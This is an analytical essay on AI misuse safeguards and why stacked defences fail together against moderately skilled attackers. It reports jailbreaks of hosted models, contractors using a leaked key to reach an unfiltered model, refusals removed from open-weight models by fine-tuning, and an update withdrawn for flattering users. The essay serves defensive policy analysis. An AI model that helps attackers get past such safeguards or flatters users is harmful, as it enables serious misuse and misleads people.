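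The bounties probably make the filters look somewhat stronger than they are. Participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back a step after being blocked. The UK institute's results were also interim. It was still working on its method when Fable 5 came out, and thought changes might let it complete the longer attacks.

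A group with enough money can make up for some of the skill it lacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attacker with the people who took part in bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the program beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic built the program to find holes before anyone else does. A well-funded group might build something similar, but it would have to send its attempts through accounts that Anthropic can monitor and ban.

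Anthropic has also had to repair its filters after release. One jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls in June 2026. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only a known technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block one that nobody has reported.

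A filter may take time to detect an attack even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. When Anthropic had the model write exploits for known flaws in a browser component, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 exchanges on average. An attacker who needs the model to do everything would gain little from those early exchanges, but one who can finish the work alone might gain more.

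Biology has a similar problem with borderline work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it gave Fable 5 filters on advanced biological research in addition to the older ones against weapons. The new filters also blocked a good deal of harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. A trained biologist is much more likely than a novice to have detailed questions about those subjects.

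In the apps, however, a blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model if that model's safeguards allow it. This may be enough for a trained person who needs help with only a few steps, but losing the stronger model could stop a novice who needs help with all of them.

### When the testers are stronger than the attacker in the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, but few of the company's testers fit that description. Anthropic expects its cyber filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". SecurityWeek also quotes the company as expecting people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around the safeguards.

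A filter can therefore be stronger than its threshold suggests. If specialists need days to get partway through, a science graduate who has never attacked an AI model should need much longer. The premise that developers build safeguards only for novices is wrong about these filters, which also slow skilled attackers, though they don't reliably stop them.

The results also apply only partly to real attackers, because attacking an AI model and growing a virus take different skills. A jailbreak specialist may not know which biological questions are worth asking, while a virologist may be able to make them look like ordinary research. The UK institute partly addressed this by adding cybersecurity experts to its team. Bounties also set fixed tasks, whereas a real attacker can look for the version of a task that the filter handles worst.

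An attacker also doesn't have to find a jailbreak personally. If a skilled person publishes one, novices can copy it until the developer fixes the filter. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks rates each one from 0 to 4, based partly on how easily others can find it. The rating also depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easily someone can turn it into an attack.

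The scale is further evidence against the premise, because jailbreaks score highest for added ability when they produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. But a jailbreak scores lower when only some of the model's answers work and the user needs expertise to pick them out. That makes sense for novices, but a moderately skilled hacker can often tell good answers from bad, so such a jailbreak may be more useful to this attacker than its rating implies. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

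### Account monitoring and bans

Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless on their own. A filter has to decide within seconds, but an investigator can compare weeks of activity across several accounts and use information from outside the conversation. This makes monitoring better suited than filtering to catching trained attackers, whose individual questions often look professional.

In one biological case, Anthropic became more suspicious of a research project because of the institution associated with its grant. An investigator who had seen only the scientific questions would have missed that clue. The National (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts it had linked to the work and was still looking for others. However, the people behind a banned account can return under another name, which is easier with accomplices and money. The hacktivist who used stolen access keys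 didn't need a new name or a new account.

After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic expanded its probes to cover the behaviour that distinguished the riskiest users. These users stood out more for linking automated steps together than for technical skill, so a moderately skilled group with good software could attract more attention than an expert who asks for occasional help.

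Investigations take people's time, however, which limits how many Anthropic can run. It aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Until such a system works, an attacker who works slowly and on a small scale has a better chance of going unnoticed, and a technician acting alone may have the patience to work that way.

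No bounty measures how well monitoring works. A fair test would be to plant a known number of skilled attackers among ordinary users and count how many the investigators find. A company's total of banned accounts is not a substitute, because it leaves out the attackers who escaped.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Skilled people have their clearest advantage over novices in programs that give vetted customers fewer restrictions. A laboratory developing a vaccine and someone with a harmful plan may make the same request, and developers may not be able to tell them apart from its wording, so they ask who is making it. Anthropic has two such programs, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program.

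Access programs for approved organisations have grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company first gave its strongest cyber model to a small group of organisations in April. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. A company can get to know a handful of partners well, but in a larger program it has to judge many strangers from their documents.

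The laboratory technician is the most likely of the four attackers imagined earlier to benefit. A technician at a real institute has a work address, colleagues who will vouch for the laboratory and a history of legitimate projects, all of which a novice lacks. If the institute qualifies, the technician may be able to use its access without applying personally. The software engineer with no biology would struggle to explain a need for virology, and the funded group might have to create a convincing company first. A ransomware crew could pose as a security firm or steal the login of a real one.

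Vetting can confirm that an institution exists and does relevant work, but it is much worse at discovering what one employee intends. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, would have passed a check of his employer and his field, because his official work was on anthrax vaccines.

The best argument for trusted access is that few scientists want to hurt anyone. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 attempts a year per million PhDs in laboratory biology, a program's 10,000 members with such PhDs would make about one attempt every 330 years, even if vetting detected no bad intentions. But these programs give the most help to people already able to use it, and someone planning an attack has a special reason to apply. If this made intent to attack 100 times as common among members, they would make an attempt about every three years.

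Trusted access need not remove every safeguard. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards as more permissive in certain subjects. But it has published no test of its vetting comparable to the bounties on its filters. Such a test could involve submitting false applications to see how many succeed. Ben_N (2026) points to the same gap in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, as does the discussion that followed it. Ben_N, who admits to being a relatively uninformed outsider, worries most about people who combine knowledge, access and intent, and asks how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs would withstand a malicious insider or a stolen account.

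From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters accidentally did not run for contractors who rated and tested its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access. Outside firms had vetted them, but many of those firms had no screening that could stop even an attacker with a basic technical background. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records that reviewers would have used. Anthropic believes an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

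Anthropic later had an AI model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This mildly suggests that bad intentions are rare among ordinary workers, although an attacker who didn't know the filters were off would have had little reason to seek the job. Vetting remains a bigger concern, because a contract job had become a form of trusted access that nobody had planned.

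A few contractors did misuse their position, exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key and using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview with no biology filters. Anthropic learned of the route from an outsider's tip and closed it the same day. Nothing in the account suggests that the contractors intended serious harm, but they had ordinary jobs and moderate technical skill, and they got further than the bounty participants did.

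### Security of the weights

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five levels of attacker.

| Security level | Operations it should usually stop | Attacker level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | OC1 |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professionals, and attacks not aimed at the company in particular | OC2 |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and malicious insiders | OC3 |
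| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | OC4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5 |

Even SL3 does not guarantee protection against every crime syndicate. The levels also cover only theft, so a company at SL5 could still have a chatbot that answers dangerous questions.

Of the safeguards on a hosted model, weight security is the one developers most clearly design with skilled criminals in mind. Two of RAND's five security levels, SL2 and SL3, directly concern the middle group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) similarly set ASL-2 security for opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 for non-state attackers, and ASL-4 for state-level attackers. For misuse of the product, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts", which describes how long an attacker tries but not how skilled they are.

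The difference follows from the kind of attack. Almost anyone can type a dangerous question, but stealing a model's weights requires breaking into a well-defended company or already working there. Novices are hardly a threat to the weights, so a security team has little reason to plan only for them. Companies have also defended valuable data against criminal gangs for decades, and know more about how those gangs work than about how a rogue biologist would use a chatbot.

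It is hard to tell how well the protection works, because companies publish their security goals in more detail than their test results. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers, but in June 2026 it gave a warning about attackers well above the middle group. It said that a determined, highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

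Several of Anthropic's planned improvements would also help against weaker attackers. By January 2027, it aims to have made progress on centralised records of all critical AI development. AI would search these records for signs of theft or sabotage by employees. It aims to complete most of a long list of security upgrades by July 2027. Within the middle group, insiders are the most likely to defeat this layer, because they can start with a valid password. Outsiders without one need the money, time and colleagues of an OC3 operation or better. Many of them would find it easier to reach the model through a stolen customer account or a contractor's job, although neither would let them keep a copy.

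### Screening of DNA orders

An attacker who gets good biological advice may still need physical DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA manufacture a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a molecule that can work in a living thing. A jailbreak does not weaken screening by DNA suppliers, because that screening is separate from the AI model.

Sequence checks have traditionally compared orders with known dangerous sequences, so they are best at catching someone who orders one without trying to hide it and less reliable against designs that don't resemble any of them. AI may make the skill needed to evade these checks easier to obtain. On ABC-Bench, a test described by Chan and colleagues, every AI agent scored above the median human expert on a group of tasks that included evading screening. In three follow-up laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from one OpenAI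 model assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Those experiments tested laboratory automation, so they do not show that a real supplier would have filled an order designed to evade screening. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could also let some users avoid outside suppliers.

Customer checks have the same weakness as trusted access to AI models. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. The technician may be able to order through an employer the supplier has known for years, and the funded group's scientist may still have a university position. Among attackers planning to use biology, those without an institution have the most trouble with these checks. The software engineer has no laboratory, so an order from them should look odd even if the sequence passes screening.

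Ben_N argues for concentrating on physical checkpoints of this kind because they can work even if a model's safeguards fail. This advantage applies only to attacks that pass through the checkpoint. A ransomware crew doesn't order DNA, and neither does someone who takes a dangerous organism from a laboratory that already has it. A job in that laboratory is more useful to such a person than any help with ordering.

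## Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Filters, account monitoring and bans protect a hosted model because it runs on the developer's servers. A person who downloads an open-weight model runs it elsewhere, so the developer can't read the questions, block the answers or ban the user. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable it. Only the effects of training then remain, namely the model's knowledge, any gaps in that knowledge, and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

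The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that soon had more than three million downloads a month. If it had had a similar fault, OpenAI could not have removed the existing copies.

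Anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Further training or direct editing of the weights can weaken refusals, and even training for a harmless purpose can do so by accident.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cases, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in that comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation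 (CAISI, 2026) had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits.

### Skill, hardware and knowledge

To get useful help from an open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed, an attacker needs a copy that someone has modified, hardware that can run it, and enough knowledge of the subject to use its answers.

Modifying a model seems to require skill at the upper end of the middle group. In Zhang's taxonomy, altering weights is in the fourth of five tiers of AI skill, which none of the four attackers imagined earlier reaches. But AI is lowering this barrier. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post on GovAI's blog, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in an open biological model over a weekend. They judge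 the resulting risk to be low. This is better evidence about the imagined software engineer than about the technician, who may never have trained a model.

The technician may not need the skill, however, because modified models spread as easily as the originals. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules, and removing a page doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

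One competent group can therefore remove the first barrier for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people can strip a model of its refusals, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. A developer can block a published jailbreak of a hosted model but cannot block a modified copy of an open-weight one. However, an attacker who downloads a modified model has to trust whoever made it, and Casper and colleagues warn that one person in a long chain of modifications can plant a hidden flaw.

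The main obstacle to getting the hardware is money. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a top gaming graphics card holds. Few individuals own hardware with that much memory, but many companies rent out access to open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

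Running the models is cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its long hacking exercises cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lone OC2 hacker's $10,000 budget would cover more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2. Renting a model can restore some of the oversight that downloading removes, because the company renting it out can monitor its customers and ban them if it chooses to.

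A software engineer with no training in biology still lacks the necessary knowledge of the field, even with a modified model and rented hardware. A trained technician or a professional hacker already has much of the knowledge needed in their own field. Redistributing modified models therefore helps most those who know their field but not how AI models work. Many of these people belong to the middle group between novices and state programs.

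### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Judged by budget alone, this attacker would fit the upper end of the moderately skilled group, but the researchers simulated the attack using OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

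They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

In biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on all the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

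The extra training barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Refusals had made no difference, because the original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but could hardly do so on a live network.

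OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions on which the company based its decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not raised it to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might still add slightly to the biological risk.

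This was a much harder test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests, the result most developers of open models had reported. But the researchers thought that more varied training data and better tools might have made the model more capable. They also did not modify the rival open models, so the comparison understated how capable an attacker could make them.

For moderately skilled attackers, the more important limit is in the first question. OpenAI tested modification by a strong, well-funded attacker, but its High level in biology concerns whether the model would help a novice create a known threat. A modified model that fell short of this level could still help a laboratory technician, so models could begin helping moderately skilled attackers before they reached the High level.

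### How far open models are behind

The study compared gpt-oss with a model from 2025, and open models have improved greatly since then. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, whose weights are private, depend on what they measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar comparison with its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, compares open and closed models on hacking, as does a newer AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

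| Source | Ability | Open model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
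| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer test | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led all open models on Raschka's index at the start of December, and Amazon Ergo led the American ones. Kimi's lag behind closed models rose from 64 to 93 days without any change in the model, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. All these figures count from the day a closed model became available to users, and developers may have had equally good models in private before that.

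A general score can also hide a weakness that matters for misuse. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts at exploit development, while the most capable hacking models did so in 20 on average. This weakness did not last long. AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to vetted customers, but about five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

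Delaying attackers' access to a capable model gives defenders time to prepare, so Uren (2026) goes too far in concluding from progress of this kind, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that arguing over access to closed models had become pointless. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Somebody still has to write and install the fixes, but several months is enough for much of that work.

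Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that pace, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. That ratio could stay the same for years while the tasks open models can complete become many times longer. An attacker only needs a model good enough for a particular crime, and once an open model reaches that level, a stronger filter on a hosted model no longer keeps the ability from them.

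The delay before open-weight models catch up with the frontier is also less useful where defenses take longer to prepare. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects, so the gap between open models and the frontier may be smaller or larger in biology than in hacking.

### Protection that survives the download

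Developers have three main ways to make a model safer before they publish its weights. They can keep dangerous material out of its training data, train it to be harder to modify later, or release it in stages.

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for biology, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't reveal it even after someone removes its refusals. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. But results vary with the subject and the method. Filtering seems to work when it covers a whole scientific field, but it seems to work much less well for a narrow topic or for general tendencies such as refusing. It may never suit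 hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

Mildly filtering a model's training data can have little effect. OpenAI removed some hazardous material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and saw no clear difference in biology.

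A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given the relevant textbook or paper. Experts are better at finding such sources, so this kind of filtering probably hinders novices more than trained biologists.

Training a model to resist modification has worked less well. Ordinary safety training usually fails within dozens of steps of further training. Researchers who develop stronger methods often report that their models withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked those models, the best resisted for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

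Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. RAND's weakest attackers, at OC1, have up to $1,000, and the attacker in the gpt-oss study had at least $1 million. Surviving a $50 attack therefore doesn't show that a defence can stop anyone in the middle group. The defence may still deter people who lack the skill or the right training data, but once one person succeeds and redistributes the modified model, others no longer need either.

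Staged release gives a developer time to watch how a smaller group uses the model and to change its plans, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to modify. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, then published the weights two weeks later under a licence that allows almost any use. Nobody has measured how much the delay reduced misuse, and attackers with any budget could wait it out. More ambitious versions of staged release keep part of the model on the developer's server, but researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

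Few developers say much about how they protect open-weight models from having their safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten organisations' most downloaded text models from 2025. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training models to resist modification or releasing them in stages. Only OpenAI reported testing what a malicious user could do by modifying the model. Some developers may have taken precautions without documenting them, but developers have little commercial reason to pay for protection that limits what customers can do with a model.

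### The case for open release

Open models have benefits that hosted models can't fully provide. AISI lists private use (no data goes back to the developer), adaptation to particular tasks, and a stable version that a company can't alter or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, which has no real commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

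Open weights can also help defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies should not control them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more.

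In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every weakness, and cites a poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would gain more, at least in the short term. Both sides may be right about different victims, since a technology company with skilled staff can put an open model to work within hours, but a small water company may have nobody to run one.

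The strongest argument for releasing a particular model is that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do, is small. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss was about marginal risk.

The weakness of the argument is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten models in a row each score three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the total rise is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and asked developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Zhang notes that the baseline is often hard to agree on.

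How much an attacker gains from a new open-weight model also depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues compared test scores, but acknowledged that a model might be riskier because it is easier to modify or run. A ransomware crew with plenty of money and a comparable model would gain little from another, while a technician with a few hundred dollars might gain a good deal from one that is no more capable but costs far less to use.

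## Whether one mistaken assumption about attackers weakens every safeguard

People usually estimate the chance that every safeguard in a stack will fail by multiplying the individual failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which one safety technique fails 1% of the time and a stack of techniques fails once in ten billion times, the result that five such techniques would give. This calculation assumes that the techniques fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends "independent and overlapping layers", but separate layers don't necessarily fail independently.

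In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness or an assumption. The term comes from engineering, where the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses it for multiple failures "from shared root causes". Such failures are a significant reason that safety systems in American nuclear plants are unavailable, according to the NRC, which regulates the plants. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, add that a common-cause failure needs a coupling mechanism, something that exposes several components to the same cause. With AI safeguards, the cause could be an attacker's skill, and the coupling mechanism could be a mistaken assumption that led designers to leave every layer weak against that skill.

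### Programs that fail on the same inputs

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, which also found substantial common failures.

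Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programs failing on it, out of all the programs people might write. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. They proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

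The variance can matter far more than the square. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the covariance is negative, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming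 a negative covariance in a real system without measuring it.

### Attackers in place of inputs

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the theory to systems that detect intruders, with attacks taking the place of inputs. For AI safeguards, the attacker's skill can play the part of difficulty:

*chance that all layers fail = the sum, over attacker types, of share of attempts × layer 1's failure rate for that type × layer 2's × layer 3's*

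To find the overall failure rate, one multiplies the layers' failure rates for each type of attacker and then averages the results. Averaging first underestimates the overall rate if every layer weakens as skill rises, because an attacker who has passed one layer is probably one of the skilled ones.

In an invented example, novices make 90% of attempts and pass each of three layers 5% of the time. Skilled attackers make the other 10% and pass each layer 50% of the time. Each layer fails on 9.5% of all attempts. If the layers failed independently, all three would fail on 0.086% of attempts, but the true figure is 1.26%, about 15 times higher.

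| Point reached | Skilled attackers' share of the remaining attempts | Chance of passing the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 10% | 9.5% |
| After the first | 53% | 29% |
| After the second | 92% | 46% |
| After the third | 99% | |

The first layer removes most novices, so the attackers who reach later layers are much more skilled than the group on which those layers' average failure rate is based. The error grows with the number of layers. The true figure is 3 times the prediction with two layers, 15 times with three and about 2,100 times with six.

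The most effective fix is to make the layers fail against different attackers. If one of the three became as strong against skilled attackers as it is against novices, and the other two stayed the same, breaches would fall about ninefold, to 0.14% of attempts.

The size of the error depends on how much attackers differ in skill. If skilled attackers passed each layer only 15% of the time, the true figure would be about twice the prediction instead of 15 times. The example also assumes that the layers fail independently for attackers of the same type. Two filters trained on similar data might fail on the same attacks, which would make the real result worse.

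### Which layers depend on the same skill

| Safeguard | What helps an attacker get past it | Safeguards that depend on much the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A believable cover story and skill with AI models | Filters, and partly monitoring |
| Filters | Skill with AI models, and requests that resemble legitimate work | Refusals, and partly monitoring |
| Account monitoring | Ordinary-looking activity, patience, and spare or stolen accounts | Partly refusals, filters and identity checks |
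| Identity checks | A real employer, a convincing company or a stolen login | Customer checks on DNA orders |
| Weight security | Hacking skill or inside access | Partly identity checks, if the attacker steals a login |
| Sequence checks on DNA orders | Skill in biological design | None directly, though a model may supply the skill |
| Customer checks on DNA orders | A real institution or a convincing company | Identity checks |

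Refusals and filters have the most in common because both depend on what the user writes. A request that looks like ordinary professional work is hard for both to catch, and often for an investigator too. Identity checks depend on legal status, which a laboratory technician may have and a jailbreak specialist may lack. Limits on materials and physical access differ from all of these because an attacker can't get a reagent by rewording a request.

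Layers help more when they have different weaknesses, as another invented example shows. Jailbreak specialists make 5% of attempts, technicians make 5%, and novices make the rest. A filter lets through 95% of the specialists' attempts and 5% of everyone else's. An identity check lets through 95% of the technicians' attempts and 5% of everyone else's. Each layer again fails on 9.5% of attempts, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.90%. The actual figure is 0.70%, because few people are good at passing both. If both layers were weak against the same 5% of attempts, the figure would be 4.75%, nearly seven times as high.

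But a technician and a specialist who work together could pass both layers 90% of the time. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Layers that work well against individuals may therefore be weak against a small team.

The formula also applies only to layers that an attacker must get past one after another. Weight security protects a separate route, because someone who steals the weights avoids the hosted safeguards. If 1% of attackers could get through the hosted safeguards and a different 1% could steal the weights, 2% could reach the model's full abilities, not the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

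Some safeguards weaken others by design. For example, trusted access can exempt a customer from filters. Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to attackers' skill. At Anthropic, one setting turned off both the biology filters and the records of contractors' conversations.

The overlap is probably a bigger problem for cybercrime than for biology. A ransomware crew needs no DNA or laboratory, so nearly all the developer's protection against it depends on checking conversations and accounts. The crew must still get past the victim's defences, but its hacking skill helps with those as well.

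### Overlap measured in AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect, using 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Combining a judge with fixed rules helped more than combining judges from different companies, which brought little or no advantage.

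Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the stack as a whole. Extra rules reduced the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught no dangerous action that a group of three judges had missed. A layer can also be weak even if it fails independently of the others. The original rules missed 53% of a set of cases about cloud computing and other subjects they did not target. Yang had too few cases that both the rules and the judges missed to establish that their failures were independent, and no attacker in the study adapted to the safeguards.

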